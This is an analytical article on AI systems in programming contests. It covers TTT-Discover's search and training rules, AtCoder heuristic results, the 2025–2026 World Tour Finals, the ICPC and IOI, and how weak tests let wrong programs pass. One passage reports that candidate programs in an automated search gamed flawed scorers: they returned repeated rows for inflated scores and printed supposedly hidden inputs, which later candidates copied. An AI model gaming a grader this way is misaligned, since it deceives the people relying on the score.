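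Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score of any program developed from s so far, and P(s) is larger when s itself ranks high. T counts all the expansions in the run, and n(s) counts those that started from s or its descendants. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as the system keeps returning to the same program, so the system eventually tries ones it has neglected. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best result for Q, rather than the average used in similar formulas for game-playing programs, because they want starting points that lead to a record even if most attempts from them fail.

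The training rule also favours the best programs. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so a program with an average score has no effect on the model. TTT-Discover gives a program with reward R a weight of e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR) over its group, minus one. Suppose three programs score 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, and β is 20. Their weights are about −0.73, −0.27 and +1.00. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like the third and less likely to write programs like the other two, even though the second has an average score. The system sets β separately for each group because a value that works early in the run is too small once the remaining improvements are tiny. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

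After the last round, the researchers submit the program with the best local score to AtCoder. They estimate that a run costs about $500.

### The official scores

Three other systems have received official scores in one or both contests since then. *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTES, which does no training during the search. According to its code page, SimpleTES runs several chains of attempts in parallel. At each step of a chain, the model proposes a few candidates, and the system keeps the best and adds selected results to the next prompt. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented Guidance-TTT, which splits the work between two models. A small model describes a change in words, and a larger one, GLM-5.2, writes the program. Only the small model is trained during the run.

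The third is AgentDiscover, which Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) built around a coding agent that plans its own search. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database and decides what to try next. When it gets stuck, a new agent with an empty memory takes over and uses the same database.

The table also includes ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system that combined several companies' models. The percentages are differences from the best human score in the contest.

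| | AHC039 | Difference | AHC058 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 566,997 | | 847,674,723 | |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | −2.88% | 848,373,282 (live) | +0.082% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | −1.58% | | |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | +0.011% | 848,414,228 | +0.087% |
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | +0.089% | 849,325,750 | +0.195% |
| Guidance-TTT | | | 850,082,731 | +0.284% |
| AgentDiscover | 577,217 | +1.80% | 848,724,866 | +0.124% |

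The AHC039 score for SimpleTES comes from a results aggregator, Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*. The same page lists TTT-Discover at 567,057, five points below the score Yuksekgonul and colleagues report, so the aggregator's numbers may not be exact.

Sampling the untrained gpt-oss-120b 25,600 times gave much worse results. The best program for AHC039 scored 554,171, which would have placed fourth, but the best for AHC058 was 8.9% behind the top human. TTT-Discover's combination of training and building on earlier programs therefore made a large difference. The training may not have been necessary, since SimpleTES scored higher in both contests with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that it did not train during the search.

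### What a lead of 65 points means

TTT-Discover scored 65 points more than the best human in AHC039. If the official test had 150 cases, both programs averaged about 3,780 points per case, with a difference of less than half a point.

Whether a lead like this could be luck depends on how much the difference between the two programs' scores varies from case to case. If the difference has standard deviation d, its average over n cases has a standard error of d/√n. A lead L is at least two standard errors only if d is no larger than L√n/2. For the AHC039 lead to meet that threshold with 150 cases, d would have to be below about 2.7 points, or 0.07% of the score. The AHC039 task is to draw a closed fishing net around as many target points as possible while leaving out penalty points. Two independently written programs will often draw different nets on the same map, so a standard deviation below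 three points is very unlikely, and the human's program might well score higher on 150 new maps.

The AHC058 leads are more credible. The totals fit a test of about 150 cases, since the best programs average about 5.7 million points per case. TTT-Discover's lead would be two standard errors if d were about 0.5%, and Guidance-TTT's would be if d were about 1.7%. AtCoder's case generator, TTT-Discover's two programs and the contestants' code are all public, so anyone could measure d by running these programs against each other on thousands of new cases. That would show which program is better far more convincingly than another official score.

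AgentDiscover's 1.8% lead in AHC039 is about as large as the gap between the best and second-best humans in that contest, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, each of AgentDiscover's entries comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues themselves advise caution about small margins. Their AHC058 program scored lower than those from SimpleTES and Guidance-TTT.

The teams also differ in how many official scores they had to choose from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they chose one program per contest based on local results and submitted it. Jiang and colleagues say SimpleTES's AHC058 figure is the highest of ten independent submissions. The highest of ten scores from equally good programs is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If the ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.07%, this would account for SimpleTES's entire lead over TTT-Discover.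 Identical code can also score differently because its speed on the judge can vary. Jiang and colleagues report one official score for each of two versions of their system and use the higher one, 850,082,731, as their main result.

Human contestants could also resubmit during AHC058, so a best-of-ten score is within the spirit of a short contest, but it isn't directly comparable to the score of a single submission.

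### From local score to official score

Guidance-TTT allows an unusually direct comparison of local and official results. Its AHC058 run produced up to 3,840 programs and tested them on 150 public cases released with TTT-Discover. By the 22nd of 30 rounds, its best program averaged 5,681,246 points per case, or about 852.2 million in total, and the best score rose further in the last few rounds. The official score was 850.1 million. If Jiang and colleagues submitted the program with the best local score, as their method prescribes, it scored at least 0.25% lower on the official cases than on the public ones.

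The 0.25% loss was almost as large as the official lead over the best human, which was 0.28%, so comparing the local total with the human's official total would have nearly doubled the apparent lead. The loss could come from the selection effect, harder official cases or a slower judge, and one program's results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Comparing two programs helps because harder cases or a slower machine should affect both similarly. Jiang and colleagues ran Guidance-TTT with a model of 8 billion parameters and again with one of 14 billion. With the larger model, the best local score was 0.46% higher but the official score was only 0.12% higher, so about three quarters of the local advantage disappeared. Selecting programs on a noisy test would produce this kind of drop, but one pair of runs is too little to estimate how large the effect usually is.

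AgentDiscover's results show that the error can also go the other way. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it with CORAL, another system in which coding agents direct their own search, on five older AtCoder contests. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the same budget. In AHC006, AgentDiscover was very slightly ahead on the public cases, but CORAL won by 0.36% on the official ones. In AHC025, where lower raw scores are better, AgentDiscover's score was 12% lower than CORAL's on 50 public cases and 26% lower in the official test. The 50 public cases may have included too few of those on which CORAL did badly.

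These differences are why the official scores matter. Defenders of a "would have placed first" claim can point out that the search never trained on the hidden cases, so a program that was good only at the local ones should have scored worse on the hidden ones. TTT-Discover chose each of its winners from 25,600 candidates, and those winners still scored above every human on cases that played no part in the choice, which a gain limited to the local cases can't explain.

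An official judge also makes cruder tricks much harder, because it is separate, has its own hidden test cases and gives no detailed feedback. In tasks outside AtCoder, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several scoring programs from earlier research accepted invalid solutions. In one database task, a program could ignore its input, return the same row repeatedly and score 0.994, while the best legitimate solution they found scored 0.737. In a task about balancing computing workloads, candidate programs printed the inputs that were supposed to be hidden, and later candidates copied in the answers.

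So the programs are good, and their scores are real. That still leaves open how they would have fared in the contest.

### What the contestants did not have

TTT-Discover started AHC039, as ShinkaEvolve had, from a program based on ALE-Agent's best solution, which would already have come fifth. ShinkaEvolve improved this to second place and TTT-Discover to first. TTT-Discover's final program assembles a net from promising rectangles and then uses simulated annealing to add, remove, stretch and slide them. One AI system found a strong approach and another spent a long time refining it, whereas a human contestant had to do both within four hours.

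In AHC058, TTT-Discover started from scratch, so this objection doesn't apply. Guidance-TTT also began with a program that its own model had written in one attempt.

Later entries to both contests could have drawn on published solutions. Sakana AI published ALE-Agent's AHC058 logs and an explanation of its winning method, and contestants' programs are also public. TTT-Discover's base model, gpt-oss-120b, can't have learned AHC058 solutions in its original training, because OpenAI released it in August 2025, four months before the contest. TTT-Discover's final program nonetheless rebuilds parts of the investment plan during annealing, much as ALE-Agent and the best human contestant did. The model may well have found this idea by trial and error, but a hint in the researchers' instructions would have had the same effect.

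Earlier exposure to the contest is harder to rule out for the newer systems. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 both came out after AHC058, so their training data may include solutions or discussions of it. Jiang and colleagues gave their models no web access. Farahbakhsh and colleagues removed the agent's web tools for these contests and told it not to look up results online. Neither precaution prevents a model from using what it learned in training.

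The difference in time is even larger. If each of TTT-Discover's 25,600 programs used its full two seconds on 150 cases, testing them all would take one processor 89 days. In four hours, the same processor could test 48 programs. Developers can run tests in parallel, and so could a well-funded live entrant, but TTT-Discover had no deadline. AgentDiscover's individual sessions on AHC039 and AHC058 could last up to 16 hours, four times as long as the contests. ALE-Agent's live AHC058 score is just 0.005% lower than TTT-Discover's, and it is much better evidence of what an AI system can do in a contest, because ALE-Agent achieved it before the contest closed, on a problem that nobody had solved before.

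Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, so they didn't leave out contests where TTT-Discover did badly. But they picked AHC039 because ShinkaEvolve had already reached second place there, and AHC058 because ALE-Agent had won it. Two first places in contests where AI systems had already done well don't show how often TTT-Discover would win in general.

AgentDiscover has a broader record. Its programs would have come first in seven contests, including AHC039, AHC058 and the five older ones. Results in the older contests depended heavily on the search system as well as the model. OpenEvolve, a simpler open-source system, used the same model and the same budget of $120 to $200 per contest, and would have placed anywhere from first to 37th.

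### People improve their programs too

Contestants can submit late too, and counting those submissions changes the rankings considerably. For the five older contests, Farahbakhsh and colleagues report each program's rank both among the original entrants and with later submissions included.

| Contest | OpenEvolve: original, with later entries | CORAL: original, with later entries | AgentDiscover: original, with later entries |
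|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st, 13th | 1st, 1st | 1st, 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th, 39th | 1st, 4th | 1st, 3rd |
| AHC015 | 15th, 130th | 4th, 57th | 1st, 5th |
| AHC025 | 37th, 51st | 2nd, 6th | 1st, 3rd |
| AHC041 | 10th, 58th | 1st, 6th | 1st, 1st |

OpenEvolve's AHC006 program would have won the contest, but twelve later submissions beat it. In AHC015, CORAL falls from fourth to 57th when later submissions are counted. A program that places near the top of the original ranking can therefore be roughly as good as what dozens of people wrote once they had more time and could read the winners' code.

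The longer ranking is the fairer comparison for a late AI entry, since everyone who submitted after the close had those same advantages. It isn't a clean comparison between AI and people, because AI systems may have written some of the later submissions. AgentDiscover stays in the top five in every contest and keeps first place in two, but in the other three at least two later programs beat it.

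## The AtCoder World Tour Finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's systems competed live in the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2025 and July 2026, so they didn't have the extra time or access to winners' code that people have when they enter a contest after it closes. The finals bring together some of the world's best contest programmers. For 2026, AtCoder offered twelve places in each of two divisions, based on people's results in its 2025 contests. The heuristic division has a single optimisation problem with no known best answer. The algorithm division has several mathematical problems with exact answers, and the judge marks each program right or wrong.

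OpenAI came second in the heuristic division in 2025 and did not enter the algorithm division. In 2026, it entered and won both.

### Second place in 2025

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists the problem as "Group Commands and Wall Planning", with a time limit of two seconds. Entrants could resubmit every five minutes, so each could see up to about 120 provisional scores. AtCoder based the final ranking on system tests with new inputs instead of those scores, which made the final a stricter test than AHC058, the short contest that ALE-Agent won.

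OpenAI's system worked without human help throughout. It started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it at the last moment. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system led for most of the ten hours.

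Dębiak declared victory based on the provisional ranking. Briefly's *Developer beats AI in coding battle* (2025) reported that he was confident the lead would hold, and it did. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a lead of about 9.5%. OpenAI finished ahead of all the other finalists.

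OpenAI's provisional score was about 43 billion, roughly a 38th of its final score, probably because the system tests covered far more cases. Point totals from the two stages are not comparable, so a news story written on the evening of a final can contain a score on a very different scale from the official one.

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for this 9.5% lead than for the tiny leads in AHC039 and AHC058. Even if the official test had only 150 cases, the lead would be at least two standard errors unless the difference between the two programs' scores had a standard deviation across cases of more than about 58% of the average score. With more cases, the standard deviation would have to be even larger.

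Dębiak won on little sleep after three days of competitions. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) also notes that he used to work for OpenAI. This matters slightly for 2026 because he provided much of the outside commentary on that year's finals.

### Two days in 2026

For the second match, AtCoder extended the heuristic final to two days and doubled first prize to 1,000,000 yen. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), anyone who beat the AI and came first would receive another 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award". According to Understanding AI, the organisers also chose a problem they thought would suit people. The extra time should have helped the humans too, at least if OpenAI's system shared ALE-Agent's weakness in long contests.

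OpenAI's system still came first and, in Dębiak's words, "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. This is one person's guess, but it may be more informative than a percentage lead, because the organisers of a heuristic contest write a scoring formula for each problem. A 10% lead can reflect a small refinement in one contest and a different class of solution in another.

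The human field was strong but not the strongest possible. Dębiak did not compete, and AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) starts with the second-place qualifier. The finalists included terry_u16, who placed second among the humans in 2025, and yosupo, who had traded the lead with ALE-Agent in AHC058. One more strong finalist would probably not have closed a gap of several days' work.

The overnight break also complicates the comparison. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second, which gave the finalists a chance to sleep. But an agent can keep writing programs and testing them locally while the judge is closed. If OpenAI's agent did this, it gained up to ten hours of work that a person could match only by staying awake. The extra time might explain part of the margin, but not all of it if Dębiak's estimate is roughly right.

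### Five exact problems in seven hours

The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours, compared with five in 2025. The problems also looked harder, since two were worth 2,500 points each, while the most valuable problem in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) was worth 2,000. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) ranks entrants by total points and uses time and wrong attempts only to break ties, so an entrant with a clear lead in points loses nothing by submitting a program that fails.

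The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the maximum of 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300, and no human solved C or E. Given the point values, tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
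| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The result was uncertain for part of the day, despite the final margin. Two hours in, the system had tried D and E several times without success, although no human had yet solved more than one problem. A, B and C alone would have given it 3,300 points, 1,000 fewer than tour1st's final score, so it would have lost if it had solved neither D nor E.

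The system and the humans also struggled with different problems. The system quickly solved C, which none of the twelve finalists solved, but spent hours on D, which at least one finalist solved. Tactics may explain some of this difference, since a finalist with limited time might reasonably try a 2,500-point problem before a 1,500-point one. Still, the results suggest that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to where an AI system will struggle.

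### What OpenAI's own tests had predicted

Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in university programming who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream of the algorithm final that he had expected the system to solve every problem. When the team tried it on earlier contests, it typically finished all the problems in under an hour. OpenAI's own tests therefore predicted the result correctly but greatly underestimated the time needed, since problem D alone took about three times as long as an entire earlier contest usually had.

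Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problems his team had seen before. The Decoder quotes Dębiak as calling both problems unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards, and their point values are consistent with this. The tests on earlier contests were therefore accurate for problems like A, B and C, which the system again solved quickly, but they included no problems like D and E, which decided the match.

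The model may also have been faster on some of the old problems because its training data included solutions to them, although there is no evidence that this happened in OpenAI's tests.

Even without either problem, a perfect record is weak evidence of how close a system is to failing. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had tried 50 old problems and solved them all. A system with a 6% chance of failing on each problem would still solve all 50 about 4.5% of the time, so the tests could not comfortably rule out a failure rate just below 6%. At 6%, the system would solve five new problems in a row only 73% of the time, even if they were no harder than the old ones.

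Solving times can be more informative than a perfect record, because a system that needs most of the available time is probably near its limit. Here the times showed no sign of trouble either. The system finished in one hour in the tests, which suggested that it would have ample time in a seven-hour contest, but it spent at least three hours of the contest on problems that the tests had given no reason to worry about. To forecast a live result, a developer would learn more from problems that the system sometimes fails than from another set that it always solves.

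Dębiak drew a different lesson from the long effort on D. He thinks AI systems are past the stage where they either solve a problem quickly or make no progress at all. If he is right, results on the hardest problems will depend increasingly on how long a system can keep working and how much computing power it has.

### Same clock, unknown computing power

OpenAI disclosed less about computing power than about any other condition. Minaiev described the 2026 system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week, plus a small "harness", software around the model that lets it use more computing power while it works on a problem. He did not say how much computing power the system used. Sakana AI, by contrast, published the number of model calls and the cost of ALE-Agent's win.

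heise online wrote that all participants in 2025 worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. That can be true of the machines that ran the finished programs, but it is very unlikely to cover the writing of them, because a leading language model needs far more hardware than a contestant's computer. The humans and the AI had the same problems, the same deadline and the same judge, but not the same resources.

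This doesn't weaken the claim that OpenAI's systems produced better programs than the finalists in the same number of hours, but it leaves open whether they did so at a reasonable cost and whether a paying user of GPT-5.6 could do the same without OpenAI's harness and budget. AtCoder's ban on automated AI search in its ordinary heuristic contests would probably also cover the harness.

The 2025 system is even harder to identify. OpenAI described it as comparable to o3, one of its reasoning models at the time, but did not say which model it was. Government Technology called it a custom model, and heise online called it a specially adapted one, but OpenAI has stressed that it does not train its systems for particular contests. Both accounts could be accurate if the adaptation was in the software around the model, but public sources don't show whether it was.

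The 2026 ban on internet access is more reassuring, though its effect is modest. It prevented the system from looking up papers or solutions to similar problems during the contest. The model could still use what it had learned in training, but human finalists also arrive with years of practice on old problems.

### Sponsorship and exhibition status

There is no good reason to think that OpenAI's sponsorship of the event in both years affected the scores. A sponsor might hope for a problem that suits its system or for generous judging, but AtCoder's automated judge scored every program, and OpenAI lost in 2025. In 2026 the organisers picked a heuristic problem to help the humans and offered a bonus for beating OpenAI.

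Sponsorship is more likely to affect which matches take place. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division in 2025. OpenAI joined that division a year later with a system that had been solving whole contests in under an hour. A company that competes only where its tests look good will win more often than one that enters everything, even if every result is genuine. However, AtCoder (2025) announced the first match in advance, so OpenAI could not quietly drop its loss the way a developer can drop a disappointing local test.

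AtCoder called all of these matches exhibitions, so OpenAI's scores are real but don't count towards titles or prizes. AtCoder published its detailed 2025 standings both with and without OpenAI, and terry_u16 is officially that year's runner-up. OpenAI also did not have to qualify. The human finalists had earned their places over a year of contests, while OpenAI's record in these finals consists of three results on seven problems. ALE-Agent's best result is weaker than that of OpenAI's systems, but its record is longer, so its typical performance is easier to judge.

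The finalists seem to have taken the AI seriously. When asked about his aims for 2026, nikaj, a heuristic finalist from Georgia, answered "Not letting AI win". AtCoder asked yosupo which competitive programmers he respected, and he said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the list. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. A month later, AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests.

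Understanding AI concluded that people had probably just had their last realistic chance of winning a programming contest against the best AI models. For contests of a few hours or two days, the 2026 results make that hard to dispute. AtCoder's longest contests run for two weeks, and Dębiak's estimate suggests that people could reach the system's two-day score well within that time. But the system would also have two weeks, and nobody knows how much more it would improve its score.

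## Programs judged right or wrong: Codeforces, the ICPC and the Informatics Olympiad

Most programming contests mark each program right or wrong, as did the algorithm final that OpenAI won at AtCoder in 2026. The judge runs the program on hidden tests and accepts it only if every answer is correct and arrives within the time limit. Developers who want to score programs themselves need their own tests, because the official ones are usually secret. According to *VeriContest* (2026), neither Codeforces, the leading site for such contests, nor LeetCode, a popular practice site, publishes its hidden tests.

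In pass-or-fail contests, gaps in a local test suite can let a wrong program pass but can't make a correct one fail. A weak suite can therefore make a program look better than it is, even if the developer wrote only one. In the optimisation contests, a single program's local score could be too low as easily as too high, and the upward bias appeared only when developers picked the best of many programs.

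### Wrong and slow programs that pass

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured this problem for AlphaCode, one of the first AI systems to write contest programs. With the original tests, an estimated 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. The developers cut the rate to 4% by altering existing inputs to create more tests and by filtering the problems. Many of the remaining programs gave correct answers but took too long. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at about 42%, citing AlphaCode's website, so nearly half the programs that passed the improved tests would have failed on the official judge.

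Only large inputs expose slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes an AtCoder problem with two size parameters. A good test generator produced inputs with both at 100,000, but in the tests that a language model had written, neither exceeded 5. A program that tries every combination of the two needs at most 25 steps on the small inputs and 10 billion on the large ones. The model had to supply the correct answer with each input, so it wrote only cases small enough to work out.

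Newer test suites also pass some incorrect programs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took AI-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. If the 40% rate applied to a system that passed local tests on half of the hard problems, the system would have solved only 30% of them.

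Adding more random tests helps less than one might expect, because random inputs tend to resemble one another. A bug that appears only when all the numbers are equal can survive thousands of them. Suppose each test exposes a bug with average probability p, and the tests' outcomes have an average correlation of ρ. By the approximation that Ma and colleagues use, n tests are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so the chance of catching the bug levels off near

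1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the limit is about 88%, however many tests the developer generates. Detection did level off in their experiments. Fifty random tests caught every known wrong submission for only 23% of the AtCoder problems. People wrote those submissions, and Ma and colleagues found that human errors vary more than those of language models, so random tests may do better on AI-written programs.

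Badly made tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran known correct solutions through the AlphaCode developers' tests and found that on 35 of 122 problems, some of them failed. Some of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by containing a zero where the problem statement allowed only positive numbers.

Official judges also accept some wrong programs. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study of 541,552 programs that AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. Extra random tests exposed at least one wrong program on 43.1% of the problems. With about 577 accepted programs per problem, this could be true even if very few programs were wrong. The official judge is still the right standard for comparisons with people, because it applied the same tests to the human entries.

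### Why CodeElo submits to Codeforces

Quan and colleagues at Alibaba avoided the problem by having a bot submit their models' programs to Codeforces, which ran them against its hidden tests. Submitting there also gave them the use of Codeforces's special checking programs, which outsiders often can't obtain and which are needed for the roughly 30% of contest problems that have more than one correct answer. Differences in hardware speed no longer mattered, because Codeforces's own machines ran the programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) partly reproduced these conditions locally by copying Codeforces's Windows compiler set-up, but a matching compiler does not guarantee matching speed.

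Quan and colleagues say their method has no false acceptances. More precisely, it accepts nothing that Codeforces would reject.

Official verdicts on individual programs do not make the resulting rating official. Codeforces gives its users Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. To estimate a model's rating, Quan and colleagues insert its score into the standings of a past contest. If it ranks m-th against n people with ratings r₁ to rₙ, its rating r is the solution of

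m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)).

Each term is the probability that one of those opponents would beat a player rated r, so the sum is the number expected to finish ahead of that player. If all n opponents had the same rating R, the solution would be r = R + 400 · log₁₀(n/m − 1).

| Rank of the model | 1,000 opponents rated 1500 | 10,000 opponents rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 1882 | 2298 |
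| 10th | 2298 | 2700 |
| 2nd | 2579 | 2980 |
| 1st | 2700 | 3100 |

Moving from second place to first adds about 120 points to the rating, even though a single problem could separate the two places. Having ten times as many equally skilled opponents raises the winner's rating by 400 points. So near the top, the formula mostly extrapolates from wins over much weaker people.

*Solvita* (2026) inserted an agent system into the standings of 12 past Codeforces rounds with 76 problems. The system reached a rating of at least 3000, in Codeforces's top tier, with each of three underlying models, while the models alone reached 2700 to 2850. Some of the rounds were in Division 2, which is for people rated 2100 or lower, and none were in Division 1 alone. In the contests that Quan and colleagues collected, the average difficulty rating was 1779 in Division 2 and 2533 in Division 1. The comparison between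 the agent system and the models alone is informative, but a rating of 3000 from these rounds is weak evidence of how the system would do against people rated 3000.

CodeElo also allows eight attempts per problem, with the usual penalty for failed ones, and assumes that a model answers within the first minute. That timing was reasonable for the models of 2024, but current models can take much longer to answer. Because Codeforces rewards speed, the assumption can now raise a simulated rating.

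Comparing simulated ratings with live ones would show how much these assumptions matter, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a current model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Codeforces has prohibited AI tools in rated rounds since September 2024, even for people who take part outside the official competition. An AI developer therefore can't openly earn a live rating to compare. Codeforces also can't check who complies, so some recent human ratings may reflect help from AI.

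### A fresh problem on the testers' own computer

Developers can still try a new problem soon after a round ends. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports such a test from November 2026. The problem came from a Division 1 round five days earlier, in which only one of 519 contestants had solved it. That contestant, Kevin114514, won the round and solved the problem in the 110th of the 120 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 minutes 31 seconds and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15 minutes 32 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned only a command for testing its approach, which could not be executed because the testers had switched off the model's tools for the first run.

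The problem was newer than the models' training data and the models had no internet access, so they could not have copied a solution. The scoring is weaker because the testers checked only small cases against a slow but reliable program. They ran 10,000 of these cases, in which each player of a board game had one to four pieces of five possible sizes. Only 15,625 such positions exist, so the tests covered many of them. On six large cases without known answers, the two programs agreed, but both used the same rule, so a mistake in it would have affected both.

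Both programs may well be correct. Codeforces allows AI freely outside rated contests, so the testers could have checked this by submitting them. The models' times are not directly comparable with Kevin114514's, because each model had one problem to solve and the contestants had seven.

### The 2025 ICPC: official verdicts outside the standings

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university teams. At its 2025 World Finals in Baku, each of the 139 three-person teams had five hours and one computer to solve 12 problems. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows St. Petersburg State University first with 11 problems, followed by the University of Tokyo with 10. No team solved problem C.

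OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI says it had the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. It sent its programs directly to an official ICPC judge, which evaluated them in parallel with the human entries. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

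OpenAI's claim that the conditions were the same needs some qualification. In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, users quoted the ICPC's own page on the event. The page said OpenAI's run took place under "ICPC oversight", but it also described a special test environment for AI, added to the local judge, and said the more restrictive championship environment did not limit OpenAI's team. The problems, deadline and verdicts matched those of the human contest, but the working conditions differed, since a human team has to share one computer while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once.

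*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, started ten minutes after the teams and solved 10 problems, including C. The ICPC ranks teams that solve the same number of problems by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt on a problem they eventually solve. Gemini's total was 677 minutes and Tokyo's was 1,116, so Gemini would have placed second among the university teams. A user in the Codeforces thread counted 17 submissions for Gemini's 10 problems. If the 677 minutes left out the penalties for the seven rejected submissions, adding them would bring the total to 817 minutes, still well below Tokyo's.

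OpenAI's lead over St. Petersburg doesn't depend on time, because it solved 12 problems to St. Petersburg's 11. GPT-5 alone would have tied with St. Petersburg on problems solved, and timing would have decided the order. By the same user's count, OpenAI passed on the first attempt for 11 problems and made 20 submissions in total, one fewer than the scoreboard lists for St. Petersburg, so its lead didn't come from extra guesses. According to that user, the ICPC reports only the type of failure, not which test failed, so a rejection reveals little about the hidden cases.

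Neither company's system appears in the ICPC's final standings. Lin and Cheng add that the ICPC confirmed Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not validate Google's system, processes or model. The official verdicts therefore establish that the programs were correct, but readers have to rely on Google's account of how the system produced them.

### OpenAI at the 2025 Informatics Olympiad

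The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students, who compete individually on six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points and has subtasks, such as the same question with smaller inputs. Each subtask has its own tests, so a program too slow for the largest inputs can still earn part of the score. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

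In 2025 the IOI had an online track for AI systems, with the same deadline and submission limit as the human contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI's system outscored every other AI entrant and all but five of the 330 human contestants. A year earlier, an OpenAI system had placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. Blockchain.News, citing OpenAI, says the 2025 system received its problems and submitted its programs through an API. The system competed live through the online track, and its score would rank sixth among the human results, but this isn't an official placing.

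OpenAI used an ensemble of general models, so the result is better evidence of general programming ability than a result from a system built for a single contest.

### How Nemotron generates and corrects programs

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA did specialise their models, and published far more about how the models work. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 past contest problems and trained two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the smaller Nano-CC and the larger Ultra-CC, on worked solutions from a stronger model. They also trained Nano-CC by rewarding programs that earned full credit.

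Their method for using the submission limit well, GenCorrect, has up to five rounds per problem:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system picks ten programs that differ as much as possible. It starts with one and keeps adding the program least similar to those it already has, so that the ten submissions cover different ideas. It then groups the remaining programs around these ten and submits one from each group.
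3. The judge returns a score for each subtask, and the system records the best result so far on each.
4. In the next round, the model sees those results and several earlier programs, and chooses an unsolved subtask to work on.

Five rounds of ten submissions use all 50 allowed. Scores add up across submissions, so if one program solves a 30-point subtask and another solves a different one worth 40 points, the system has 70 points.

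Ficek and colleagues first ran this on the 2025 Olympiad, a year after it took place. The gold medal threshold was 438.3 out of 600.

| | One program per problem | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 360.6 | 468.2 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 343.9 | 502.0 |

Nano-CC was ahead after the first round, but Ultra-CC gained far more from the judge's feedback. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge gives no partial scores, feedback helped much less. Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved and then stopped improving.

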